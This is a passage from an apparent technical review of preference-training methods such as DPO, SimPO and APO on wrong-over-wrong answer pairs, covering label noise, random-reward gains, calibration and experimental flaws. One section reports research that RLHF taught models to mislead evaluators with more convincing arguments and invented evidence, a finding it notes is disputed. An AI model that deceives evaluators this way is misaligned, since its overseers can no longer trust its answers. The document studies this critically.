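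The damage may be confined to the final answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that a model whose performance in mathematics had collapsed after training with majority-vote rewards did about as well as before on programming and general knowledge. Rewards based on the model's confidence caused broader damage.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the tendency of unrelated questions to end up with the same answer to parameters that affect all problems at once. A theory that treats each problem separately cannot explain this tendency. A change that makes 0 more likely everywhere is rewarded on every problem, while a change that helps with one problem is rewarded only on that problem, so the shared change gains an advantage as the training set grows. This fits an earlier finding, cited in the paper, that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong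 with 512 or more. Removing the shared direction from the model's output prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

DPO on vote-based pairs differs in that the labels stay fixed during a round, so the model cannot raise its own reward as it trains. When all the samples agree, there is no second answer to reject, so the problem drops out of the data. But a vote of seven to one still has a weight of 0.75, whether or not the seven are right. Rejected answers had also become hard to find, so Prasad and colleagues sampled eight more answers at a higher temperature, which makes sampling more random. Two rounds of this training did not end in the same collapse, but many rounds plausibly could.

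Majority votes can sometimes replace a check against reference answers, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when. It says the broader question of when training without labels works is unsettled, and notes that apparent gains can come from contamination, meaning the model has already seen the test questions. Prasad and colleagues guarded against one form of this on the mathematics benchmarks by starting from a base model, because the instruction-tuned version might already have been trained on the reference answers.

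### Feedback that rewards persuasion

Human labellers, like judges, may prefer the better-argued of two answers if they cannot tell which is closer to the truth. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes models more persuasive without making them more correct. They trained with reinforcement learning rather than DPO, using a reward meant to imitate human judgement.

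In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other task, evaluators had ten minutes to check a program. After the model was trained, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for answers about passages, depending on the reward model, and by 14 points for programs, but correctness barely changed.

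Wen and colleagues then looked at questions the model got wrong both before and after training. On the passage task, where training used a reward model built for that task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of these wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. For programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model's arguments were less often self-contradictory, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators wrote.

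These results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, and may explain much of the outcome. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but the percentages above are not a reliable measure of how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

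Wrong-over-wrong pairs would be especially exposed to this incentive. The passage task has only two options, so two wrong answers to the same question must make the same choice, and a labeller can compare only their arguments. If the labeller prefers the more convincing argument, DPO trains the model to defend the same error more convincingly. In open-ended tasks, one wrong answer can be closer to the truth than another, but the label reflects this only if the labeller or judge can detect it.

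## Experiments that train with DPO on wrong answers only

Even the best judge labels in the previous section misorder about three in ten pairs of wrong answers. Yao and colleagues trained a model on labels like these. On average, the model answered more questions correctly, its remaining wrong answers were closer to correct, and its confidence better matched its accuracy. The gains vary a lot between tasks, and it is unclear how much of them came from ranking the wrong answers.

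### How the training worked

Yao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and QLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves memory by storing the original weights at low precision and adjusting only a small set of added ones. Each run used wrong-over-wrong pairs from one of four tasks: three-blank puzzles, biographies, commonsense questions or shortest paths. Llama had written all the answers in half of the runs, while the answers in the rest came from Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

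The experiments used four sets of labels for each task and source of answers, for a total of 32 runs. GPT-4o supplied three of the sets: pairwise verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped positions, grades for the half of pairs with the largest margins, and grades for the tenth with the largest margins. The wrongness proxies supplied the fourth, so those labels always agree with the proxy.

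Yao and colleagues report 4,000 pairs per run, but some runs cannot have had 4,000 distinct pairs. Ten answers to a question form at most 45 pairs, and the shortest-path training set has about 304 questions, so the top tenth of Llama's own pairs contains fewer than 1,400. Those runs must have repeated pairs, used fewer than 4,000, or drawn on more samples than the paper describes.

### Gains on four tasks

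The table shows averages over the eight runs on each task. Accuracy changes are in percentage points, and a fall in expected calibration error (ECE) is an improvement.

| Task | Accuracy before | Change in accuracy | Change in proxy score | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-blank puzzles | 55.5% | +3.2 | +0.057 | −0.013 |
| Biographies | 2.7% | +5.3 | +0.135 | −0.055 |
| Commonsense | 66.9% | +1.4 | +0.025 | −0.001 |
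| Shortest paths | 14.2% | +8.3 | +0.079 | −0.107 |
| All four | | +4.5 | +0.074 | −0.044 |

The overall averages include the runs with proxy labels, which require reference answers. Without those runs, the gains are similar, at 4.5 points in accuracy, 0.071 in proxy score and 0.040 in ECE.

The largest gains in accuracy were on shortest paths. With Llama's own answers and the top tenth of GPT-4o's grades, accuracy rose from 14.2% to 29.2%, and with answers from all three models it reached 30.3%. The other six runs on this task ended between 17.9% and 22.6%.

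The accuracy gains on biographies are not separate evidence from the proxy gains. The proxy is the percentage of a biography's claims that retrieved passages support, and Yao and colleagues count a biography as correct if that percentage is above 90%. Any general rise in the percentage will therefore move some biographies above 90%.

The source of the answers made little difference. Accuracy rose by 4.2 points on average with Llama's own answers and by 4.9 with the mixed ones. Yao and colleagues state that mixing reduced the accuracy gain for labels from the top half of grades, and suggest that learning from one's own mistakes may matter more. Their results table shows the opposite, with gains of 2.8 points for Llama's own answers and 3.8 for the mixed ones.

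### Most of the calibration gain is an accuracy gain

Calibration worsened in 9 of the 32 runs: four on puzzles, four on commonsense and one on biographies. In the worst case, on puzzles, ECE rose from 0.235 to 0.315. Calibration improved in all eight runs with pairwise labels. Yao and colleagues suggest that margin filters harm calibration because they remove the close comparisons, from which a model might learn to make fine distinctions.

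ECE can also fall because more answers are right. If a model is overconfident in every confidence bin, ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE and accuracy gives the average confidence. On biographies, average confidence was 0.603 before training and 0.601 on average afterwards, so the model was about as confident as before but right more often. On shortest paths, average confidence fell only from 0.791 to 0.767, and the rise in accuracy accounts for about three quarters of the improvement in ECE.

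In the run that reached 29.2%, the same sum rose from 0.79 to 0.87, so the model apparently became more confident as well as more accurate. This fits the squeezing effect, in which DPO concentrates probability on answers that were already likely.

### Comparison with right-over-wrong pairs

Yao and colleagues repeated the training with pairs ranking a right answer above a wrong one, and with an equal mixture of these and the wrong-answer pairs. They left out biographies, which have no single right answer. The table gives accuracy and, where the labels varied, the range over eight runs.

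| Training pairs | Puzzles | Commonsense | Shortest paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 66.9% | 14.2% |
| Wrong-over-wrong | 56.5–62.7% | 66.0–69.8% | 17.9–30.3% |
| Half of each | 66.5–78.5% | 65.5–74.8% | 13.7–30.8% |
| Right-over-wrong, Llama's answers | 80.5% | 69.2% | 15.3% |
| Right-over-wrong, mixed answers | 78.7% | 71.1% | 26.8% |

On puzzles, right answers helped far more than ranking wrong ones. On shortest paths, right-over-wrong pairs from Llama's own answers barely helped, and every wrong-over-wrong run did better, possibly because Llama solves so few of these problems. Right-over-wrong pairs can come only from questions it got right at least once, so they cover fewer and easier questions than wrong-over-wrong pairs.

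Yao and colleagues recommend using both kinds of pair, partly because a mixture gave the best average calibration, reducing ECE by 0.107. But wrong-over-wrong pairs alone, labelled the same way, reduced ECE by 0.100 on the same three tasks. The paper also reports the same shortest-path proxy score, accuracy and ECE for both runs, to three decimal places, so one entry may be a copying error.

### Tasks where it did not help

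Yao and colleagues also tested whether the improvement carried over to related tasks. They tested the commonsense models on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a short text, and the shortest-path models on maximum-flow problems. The average gain in accuracy was 0.2 points. On HellaSwag, accuracy fell in six of eight runs.

The average proxy score rose by 0.118, but nearly all of that came from maximum flow, where the score for wrong answers rose from 0.112 to about 0.34 with labels from GPT-4o. The HellaSwag score rose by 0.008. The maximum-flow proxy measures how far the proposed flow is from the true one, so a model could raise its average substantially just by avoiding extreme values.

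They also trained on MedMCQA (multiple-choice medical questions) and SciBench (university science problems), neither of which has a wrongness proxy. Accuracy went from 56.6% to between 54.8% and 56.5% on MedMCQA, and from 10.5% to between 6.8% and 10.8% on SciBench. Only one of the eight runs improved accuracy, by 0.3 points.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the method needs tasks on which wrong answers differ clearly in quality. That may be right, but training with judge labels never uses the proxy, so someone could run it on any task with no obvious warning if it was about to fail. Hard science problems are also closer to the method's intended use than the puzzles are.

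### The shortage of right answers was simulated

Yao and colleagues filtered out the correct samples, which a trainer without reference answers could not do. If two answers were drawn independently from Llama, both would be wrong about 74% of the time on shortest-path questions but about 11% of the time on commonsense questions, so most unfiltered commonsense pairs would contain at least one right answer. The filter probably makes the test harder than real training would be in this respect, because a model usually learns more from pairs that rank a right answer over a wrong one, provided that the judge labels them correctly.

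The test is easier in one respect, because many of the wrong answers come from questions Llama is able to answer. It gets more than half of the puzzles and two thirds of the commonsense questions right. Training might only have made Llama more likely to use an ability it already had, so the result may not hold for problems it never solves.

The judge was also much stronger than the student. GPT-4o made few errors on the puzzles, for example, and a judge that can work out the right answer can use it to rank the wrong ones. The labels then transfer some of GPT-4o's knowledge to Llama. This is useful, but it isn't possible for problems that no available model can solve.

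Reference answers may have influenced training in a third way, through the choice of settings. Yao and colleagues searched 81 combinations of three learning rates, three schedules, three levels of weight decay and three training lengths, using a validation set about as small as the test set. They warn that results are sensitive to these choices, and the other losses they tried mostly failed without further tuning. Someone training without reference answers would have to choose the settings another way.

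The listed checkpoint is the base version of Llama 3 8B, which Meta had not tuned to follow instructions. Such a model may score lower because its responses ramble or lack a final answer. Preference training on well-formed wrong answers could correct that without improving the model's reasoning.

### How much could be chance

An 8:1:1 split of the data leaves about 62 test questions for three of the tasks and 38 for shortest paths. The reported shortest-path accuracies are all consistent with scoring ten answers per question, so the rise from 14.2% to 29.2% would be an increase from 54 to 111 correct answers out of 380.

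Ten answers to the same question are correlated, since a model will usually get an easy question right several times. The 95% margin of error on the gain of 15 points would be about 6 points if the answers were fully independent, and about 18 points if all ten were always right or wrong together. The actual margin is somewhere between these, and testing both models on the same questions narrows it a little. The shortest-path gain is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

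Smaller gains are much less certain. A 4.5-point rise on the puzzles would be within the 5.5-point margin of error even if all the answers were independent.

The strongest evidence for the result is that accuracy rose in 30 of the 32 runs and the proxy score rose in all of them. But the eight runs on each task share the same test questions and the same measurement of the untrained model, so if that measurement was low by chance, all eight would look like improvements. Treating each task's average as a single observation gives a mean gain of 4.5 points, with a margin of error of about 4.7.

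Those margins don't include the randomness of training, because Yao and colleagues used one random seed throughout. Repeated runs can differ enormously. In one reinforcement learning experiment with random rewards, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies*) trained the same model 16 times on the same set of answers. The average gain was 4.5 points, but the best run raised accuracy from 13.5% to 80.0%. DPO on judge labels may well vary less between runs, but we can't tell from a single seed.

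### An average over the answers that stay wrong

The proxy score averages only the answers that are still wrong, so it can fall when near misses become correct. It can also rise even if none of the remaining wrong answers has improved. If two wrong answers score 0.8 and 0.2, correcting only the first lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.2, while correcting only the second raises it to 0.8.

This affects comparisons between the puzzle runs. The run with pairwise labels on Llama's own answers and the run with the top tenth of grades were equally good when each right answer gets a score of 1 and the scores are averaged over all answers. This average is the share of blanks that the model filled correctly, and it rose from 0.762 to 0.804 with pairwise labels and to 0.805 with grades. The proxy rose by only 0.009 with pairwise labels, compared with 0.066 with grades, but the run with pairwise labels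 also produced more right answers.

On shortest paths, the same calculation shows the average for wrong answers rising from 0.786 to 0.892 in the run that reached 29.2%. Correcting near misses alone would have lowered this average, so the rise suggests that the other wrong routes improved as well.

### Did the ranking cause the gain?

If the model learned from the order of the wrong answers, more accurate labels should have produced larger gains. Across their runs, Yao and colleagues found that label accuracy had a correlation with improvement of 0.26 for the proxy score, 0.002 for accuracy and −0.013 for calibration. With 32 data points, even 0.26 is compatible with no relationship. Biographies were an exception, with a clear positive relationship on all three measures.

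The runs on Llama's own answers show the same thing. The label accuracies in this table are averages over the four tasks.

| Labels | Label accuracy | Change in accuracy | Change in proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise verdicts | 63% | +4.1 | +0.054 |
| Grades, top half | 64% | +2.8 | +0.064 |
| Grades, top tenth | 69% | +6.0 | +0.090 |
| Wrongness proxy | 100% | +4.1 | +0.085 |

On shortest paths, the model reached 29.2% after training on labels that were 65% accurate, compared with 18.2% after training on fully accurate ones. The choice of pairs might explain the difference, because the grade filter also selects pairs with large differences in quality, while the proxy labels include close pairs. But on maximum flow, all six kinds of run with GPT-4o's labels had proxy scores between 0.33 and 0.35, with or without a margin filter, compared with 0.15 and 0.20 for the runs with proxy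 labels. The model seems to have learned something useful from GPT-4o's preferences besides closeness to the right answer, perhaps a clearer way of setting out a solution.

DPO can learn from noisy labels. Labels that are right 65% of the time, with independent errors, have the same average effect as label smoothing with $\varepsilon=0.35$. With $\beta=0.1$, the gap then stops growing at about 6.2, so the labels still move the model in the right direction. Random labels correspond to $\varepsilon=0.5$ and an ideal gap of zero. They give DPO no consistent direction, though in a small dataset they can still move the model in one direction by chance.

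Label errors that follow a pattern can do more harm than random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports that a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on clean labels ranked 63.3% of pairs of ordinary chatbot answers correctly. Flipping 40% of the labels at random reduced this to 57.0%, but flipping only 10% in a way that depended on length reduced it to 51.7%. A judge's errors are seldom random, so overall label accuracy may be a poor guide to what a model learns.

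The experiments lack a control that trains on the same pairs with shuffled preference labels. If the model still improved, the ranking could not be the cause. A second useful control would be supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone, to show how much the model gains from imitating well-formed attempts.

### Random rewards can also raise scores

Such controls matter because some models improve after training on signals that carry no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the right answers. An earlier version of the paper, which Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote, reports a gain of 24.6 points from rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label.

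Random rewards often did nothing for Llama 3 or OLMo 2, two model families from other developers. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to the existing habit of Qwen's maths models of reasoning by writing code without running it. GRPO limits how far one update can change a probability, and they argue that this limit, called clipping, favours whatever the model already tends to do. During training with spurious rewards, the share of answers that used code reasoning rose from 65% to over 90%, and Qwen's answers are more often right when they use it.

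Other researchers dispute this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes evidence that Qwen had seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this view by identifying layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

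*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points instead to the model's strength. A model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce, so the reward does less damage. *Mirage or Method?* similarly finds that such effects depend on how well the pretrained model can already do the task when given several attempts.

Part of the effect may come from poor measurement. Chandak and colleagues compared the pre-training-run scores reported in seven popular papers with official or standardised scores for the same models, and found that most of the papers had understated them. In quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the original did when properly tested. They suspect that training mainly taught the models to use the expected answer format, which a better prompt could have achieved. The same worry applies to a base version of Llama.

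Mao and colleagues have evidence that neither memorised test questions nor accuracy alone can fully explain the gains. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2, from before and after the start of a training phase with more task-focused data, on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the earlier checkpoint had written the answers, it gained an average of 0.6 points on newly generated arithmetic problems, while the later one gained 4.5. In another experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% without it. Something in the starting model responds to a description of the type of task, even when there is no question to answer.

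How far this applies to Yao and colleagues' work is hard to judge. They used DPO, which has no clipping, and Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards leave performance flat under simpler reinforcement learning methods but can raise or lower it considerably under GRPO. Their student was also a Llama model, and *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* found Llama relatively fragile. With some reference answers replaced by the model's own most frequent wrong answer, Qwen models tolerated up to 70% of such labels on mathematics and science. Llama got worse at 50%, as did Qwen on graph problems. A Llama model learning about graphs therefore seems unlikely to gain from an arbitrary signal, which counts in favour of the shortest-path result. However, Mao and colleagues saw the same response to random tokens in Llama 3.1 8B.

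Wrong labels can harm even models that tolerate many of them. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that training still worked well with 60% wrong labels. At 90%, training on about 120 correct labels and 1,100 wrong ones worked less well than training on a single correct example. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward baselines as a routine check, and shuffled labels would be the equivalent for DPO.

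### Near misses as negative examples

Wrong answers can also be useful without any ranking. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained one copy of a model on right answers to multiple-choice questions and another copy on wrong ones, then scored each option by

$$\log p_{+}(y\mid x)-\log p_{-}(y\mid x)$$

where $p_{+}$ is the probability under the first copy and $p_{-}$ the probability under the second. An option scores well if the copy trained on wrong answers finds it unlikely.

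On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Mistral 7B scored 60.0% before training and 66.3% after SFT on right answers. Adding the copy trained on wrong answers raised this to 81.2%. Most of the improvement, nearly 15 points, came between 64 and 128 wrong examples. Results were similar when the untrained model replaced the copy trained on right answers, so that all the training data were wrong. Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers cannot teach a model much science, so the model must already have had the knowledge.

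Near misses worked best as wrong answers, such as "salt water" when the question asks which substance is a compound and the right answer is table salt. But even answers from an unrelated benchmark, such as "is playing the piano", brought accuracy to about 70%, still better than SFT. These answers contain no information about chemistry, but training on them may teach the second copy which phrases are likely regardless of the question. Subtracting its score would then correct for that.

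This is not evidence that DPO on wrong answers improves what a model writes. The scoring method needs a list of options to choose from, and Hamdan and Yuret say it cannot easily generate text. The gain may also depend on how the wrong options were made. Accuracy reached 96.3% on HellaSwag, but language models wrote that benchmark's wrong endings, so the second copy could have learned to recognise machine-written text.

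Hamdan and Yuret gained most by making near misses less likely, but in a wrong-over-wrong pair the near miss is the chosen answer, and DPO favours it over a worse one. A margin filter moves training further from their approach, because it selects pairs in which the rejected answer is much worse. If the benefit comes mainly from learning to reject plausible mistakes, the best pairs may be those in which even the rejected answer is nearly right, and judges find these pairs hardest to order. Lee and colleagues found small gains with pairs of incorrect solutions, but their results do not show whether the gains came from the chosen answers or the rejected ones.

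## Comparisons of objectives on the same wrong pairs

The previous section's training runs used only DPO, so they cannot show whether other losses would work on the same pairs. In an appendix, Yao and colleagues repeated the shortest-path training with IPO, SimPO, ORPO and SPPO. Only DPO helped, but it was apparently also the only loss they tuned. SimPO worked well in another experiment on pairs from weak models.

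### Four other losses on shortest-path pairs

The comparison used the same six sets of pairs for every loss, taken from the DPO runs with GPT-4o's labels. SimPO collapsed on all six sets and IPO on four, while ORPO and SPPO left the model worse than before training. DPO raised accuracy by an average of 9 points and improved the proxy score and calibration.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the other losses are sensitive to noise and recommend stable methods such as DPO. They also concede that the others are unusable here "without hyperparameter tuning", which weakens the recommendation because DPO was tuned. Their search over 81 combinations of settings covered the main DPO runs and the runs on right-over-wrong pairs. They describe no search for the other losses and don't say whether they ran them with DPO's best settings or with software defaults. The search also didn't vary any parameter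 specific to a loss, such as IPO's $\tau$ or SimPO's $\beta$ and $\gamma$. They therefore compared one tuned loss with four apparently untuned ones, using a single random seed and about 38 test questions.

SPPO is also at a disadvantage because it needs estimated win rates, and a fixed pair only shows which answer won. If the win rates are set to 1 and 0, SPPO aims to raise the chosen answer's log-probability by $\eta/2$ and lower the rejected answer's by the same amount. It then always raises the less wrong answer's probability, even if that answer would lose to most of the model's other answers.

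### Is label noise to blame?

The labels are noisy, with between 35% and 40% of those on Llama's own shortest-path answers putting the two routes in the wrong order. The obvious check is to train with the same losses on error-free labels, which Yao and colleagues had from the wrongness proxy but left out of this comparison.

The formulas give some support to the noise explanation for IPO, because IPO's gradient grows with the distance between the gap and its target. Suppose the target is 5 and a pair is mislabelled. As the model learns from correctly labelled pairs, the gap on this pair may move 45 away from the target. The distance then grows from 5 to 50, and the pair's weight in the gradient becomes 10 times what it was at the start. In DPO a pair's weight starts at 0.5 and can never exceed 1, so the weight of a mislabelled pair can at most double.

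Averaged over many pairs, though, random label errors only shrink IPO's ideal gap. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the gap becomes $1-2\varepsilon$ times the target. With 35% of labels wrong, a target of 5 becomes 1.5, which is unlikely to cause collapse. The danger comes from large individual updates, which a lower learning rate would shrink.

The explanation does not fit SimPO well, although SimPO did worst. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, a pair of answers with equal scores starts with a weight of 0.73, and the weight cannot exceed 1. A mislabelled pair can therefore gain even less influence than it can in DPO.

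A likelier cause is that SimPO keeps widening the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities for much longer than DPO does. SimPO measures this gap per token, and with these settings the weight on a pair falls to one half only when the gap reaches 0.5 per token. For two answers of 200 tokens, that is a difference of 100 between their total log-probabilities. In DPO with $\beta=0.1$, the weight is already below 0.05 when the gap between the totals has grown by 30. SimPO also has no reference model to keep the student near its starting point, so several epochs at a high learning rate could easily move it too far, with or without label noise. This is a conjecture from the formulas, but a run with fewer steps or a lower learning rate would test it.

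### SimPO on pairs from two weak models

Geng and colleagues had much better results with SimPO. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on instructions. The chosen answers came from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct and the rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct. The trained model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 62.4 with SimPO and to 63.4 with DPO. Its MATH score rose from 31.2 to 40.6 with SimPO and to 42.6 with DPO.

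Most of DPO's lead over SimPO comes from AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares answers to general instructions. DPO scored 36.1 and SimPO 28.4. Over the other ten benchmarks, DPO's lead averaged 0.3 points, and SimPO scored higher on four, including both programming tests.

The two SimPO experiments differ in nearly everything except the loss:

| | Shortest-path experiment | Weak-model experiment |
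|---|---|---|
| Student | Llama 3 8B, base version | Tülu-3-8B-SFT |
| Pairs | about 4,000, all wrong-over-wrong | 100,000 or 200,000, many with a right answer |
| Quality of labels | 60–65% correct on Llama's own answers | GPT-4o agrees with 80.5% |
| Learning rates | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ in the search for DPO | $5\times10^{-8}$ to $3\times10^{-7}$ |
| Passes through the data | 1, 3 or 5 in the search for DPO | 1 |
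| SimPO settings tried | no search described | up to 32 |
| Result with SimPO | collapse on all six sets | gain of 5.2 points |

The learning rates are not directly comparable because QLoRA usually needs a higher one. Any of the differences in the table could still explain why one experiment failed and the other succeeded.

Geng and colleagues tuned DPO and SimPO almost equally. For SimPO they varied the dataset size (two values), the learning rate (four) and the pair of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ (four), which gives 32 combinations, and the ranges for DPO also give 32. They then ran the best DPO configuration with five random seeds and reported the best result, but they mention no such step for SimPO. If scores are normally distributed across seeds, the best of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, so some of DPO's one-point lead may be luck.

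Their DPO also departs from the standard version by dividing each log-probability by the answer's length, as SimPO does, so the two losses differ only in the reference model and the margin. The good result for SimPO therefore suggests that a student can learn from weak pairs without a reference model. It is not evidence about pairs of wrong answers, since Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct gets 77.7% of GSM8K problems right.

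### Matching the loss to the chosen answers

APO-zero and APO-down address whether a loss should raise or lower the likelihood of a poor chosen answer. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used these two losses and three others to train a student model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. One dataset took both answers from UltraFeedback, where most of the chosen answers came from models weaker than the student. In another, the student wrote both answers and GPT-4 Turbo picked the better one. In the remaining two, the student's answer was always the rejected one. The chosen answer was GPT-4 Turbo's light revision of it in one dataset and a new answer by GPT-4 Turbo in the other.

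The other losses were DPO, SFT on the chosen answers, and KTO-pair. KTO-pair is a version of Kahneman-Tversky optimisation for preference pairs, and its gradient raises the chosen answer's probability above its starting value. The main test was MixEval-Hard, a collection of hard questions with known answers, in its June and August 2024 versions, on which the student initially scored 41.5% and 40.5%. The table gives the change in score in percentage points, with June first, averaged over 18 checkpoints from each run.

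| Pairs | DPO | SFT | KTO-pair | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from other models, mostly weaker | −0.7 / +2.9 | −1.6 / +0.4 | −2.9 / +1.2 | −2.0 / +1.3 | +0.6 / +3.5 |
| Both from the student | +0.6 / +2.7 | −0.9 / +2.6 | −0.5 / +1.1 | 0.0 / +2.2 | +1.6 / +3.1 |
| Revision over the student's answer | −1.7 / +2.8 | −0.9 / +0.9 | +0.8 / +2.9 | +2.9 / +4.4 | −5.2 / −3.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's answer over the student's | −6.9 / −4.4 | +0.5 / +2.7 | −5.2 / +0.5 | −2.7 / −12.0 | −12.5 / +0.2 |

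The top row is the closest to training on bad answers. There, all three methods that raise the probability of the chosen answer did worse than DPO on both versions of the test, and APO-down did better. With revisions as the chosen answers, the order reversed and APO-down was harmful. This is good evidence that whether training should raise or lower the probability of the chosen answer depends on how that answer compares with what the student already produces.

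The results for pairs written by the student are less clear. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues count them as a success for APO-zero, whose best checkpoint beat the best checkpoint of every other loss on both versions. But APO-down was ahead on both when averaged over the checkpoints. A trainer without reference answers cannot pick the best checkpoint by its test score, so the average is the better guide for the tasks that motivate wrong-over-wrong training.

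In the bottom row, the August figures for APO-zero and APO-down appear to have been swapped. APO-down went from the worst result in June to a small gain in August, and APO-zero did the reverse. The standard deviation between checkpoints also switched, going from 1.4 points in June to 5.4 in August for APO-zero and from 5.0 to 1.2 for APO-down. If the August entries are swapped back, APO-zero beats DPO and APO-down is worst in both versions, as one would expect when the chosen answers are better than the student's. SFT was still the best choice for these pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that the two answers in each pair differed in too many irrelevant ways for a comparison to be informative.

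The June figures for SFT also contain an error in the top row, where the reported best checkpoint (−1.95) is below the average of all checkpoints (−1.63). The June SFT entries in the next two rows are identical to two decimal places, which may be another copying mistake.

Every loss used the same learning rate, and every loss except SFT used $\beta=0.1$. The losses may still not have been equally well tuned, because a learning rate that suits one may be too high for another. The choice of test questions also mattered more than the choice between DPO and APO-down. In the top row, the same DPO checkpoints lost 0.7 points on one version of the questions and gained 2.9 on the other, although APO-down kept its lead on both. With one training run per entry, leads of 0.7 and 1.4 points are at most weak evidence of a difference.

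### Predictions from the gradients

According to the earlier analysis, a loss that strongly raises the probability of the chosen answer should teach the model to repeat that answer's mistakes. The top row of the table fits this prediction. So does ORPO's failure on the shortest-path pairs, since ORPO's loss is mostly SFT on the chosen answer. But the ORPO result is weak evidence, because any badly tuned loss can make a model worse, and SimPO, which has no SFT term, did even worse.

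IPO should be gentler than DPO because its loss stops at a fixed gap, but only if the target is suitable and the steps are small. Its result goes against that expectation, though Yao and colleagues report neither IPO's target nor its learning rate.

The predictions about the chosen and rejected answers have better support. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked the probabilities of both answers on 100 held-out pairs from each dataset. Early in training, the probabilities under DPO moved as they did under APO-zero, as the gradients predict. Later both fell, as they did under APO-down, which matches the account of likelihood displacement. On every dataset, both answers remained most probable under APO-zero and least probable under APO-down.

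APO-down, which pushes down both answers in a pair, did best on pairs of answers from other models. This seems to conflict with the squeezing effect, which makes it risky to push down improbable answers, because answers from other models are improbable under the student. One possible explanation is that squeezing moves probability to the student's own most probable answers, which in this dataset were usually better than the chosen ones.

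Geng and colleagues saw what may be the opposite case. Only two of their 21 DPO runs with pairs of Qwen models hurt the student. In those two runs, both answers in each pair came from models much stronger than the student, and both lost probability during training. They suspect that DPO was making good behaviour less likely. APO-zero would be the natural loss to try on those pairs, but they did not compare losses there.

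Several predictions about wrong-over-wrong pairs remain untested by these experiments:

- The correct answer should gain at first when the rejected error is the more common one, and lose when the chosen error is. All three papers report final scores, but none follows the correct answer's probability during training.
- A likelihood term should help briefly in the first of these cases and then do harm. Testing this requires a comparison between DPO with and without the term, at many points in training.
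- The choice between APO-down and APO-zero should depend on how good the student's usual answers are. For Llama, APO-down should be better on the commonsense questions, which it usually gets right, while APO-zero could well be better on shortest paths.
- SimPO should damage correct opening steps when the less wrong answer is longer. None of the experiments separates pairs by length.

### A fairer test

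A better comparison could use shortest-path problems, because a program can generate as many as needed and solve them exactly. With 2,000 new test questions and one answer to each, the margin of error on a difference between two models would be about 2.5 percentage points at these accuracies. The student would write all the answers, and every loss would train on the same wrong-over-wrong pairs.

An experimenter could test the noise explanation by taking labels from the wrongness proxy and flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of them at random. If SimPO and IPO fail because of noise, they should work on the clean labels and get worse as errors increase. If they also collapse at 0%, something other than label noise is the cause. Flipping 50% would give the shuffled-label control that the original experiments lacked.

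Each loss should get the same number of trial configurations, which vary the learning rate and the loss's own parameters over ranges wide enough that the best values are not at the edge. The experimenter would choose the best configuration on separate validation questions, run it again with at least five new seeds, and report the average of those runs instead of the best. Publishing the results of all the configurations would also be useful, because a loss that works in 25 of 32 is more valuable to someone without reference answers than one whose best result is slightly better but which works in only two.

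The comparison would need a modest amount of compute. Geng and colleagues took four to six hours on one node of H100 processors to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on 100,000 pairs. At that rate, a single pass through 4,000 pairs would take 10 to 15 minutes, so training 32 configurations of each of eight losses would take about 50 hours at one noise level, plus the time for sampling and testing.

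The hardest part is tracking the correct answer, because a model can write the same solution in many ways, and the log-probability of one version may fall merely because the model now phrases things differently. The experimenter could record the log-probabilities of several correct solutions that the student wrote before training, alongside those of the chosen and rejected answers. At each checkpoint, the experimenter could also draw 100 new samples per question and count how often the student ends with the correct route, the less wrong one, the more wrong one or something else. Sorting the questions by which error was more common at the start would then directly test the rule from the four-answer example and show, for each loss, where the probability taken from the two wrong answers goes.

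## Factuality tuning on answers that are partly wrong

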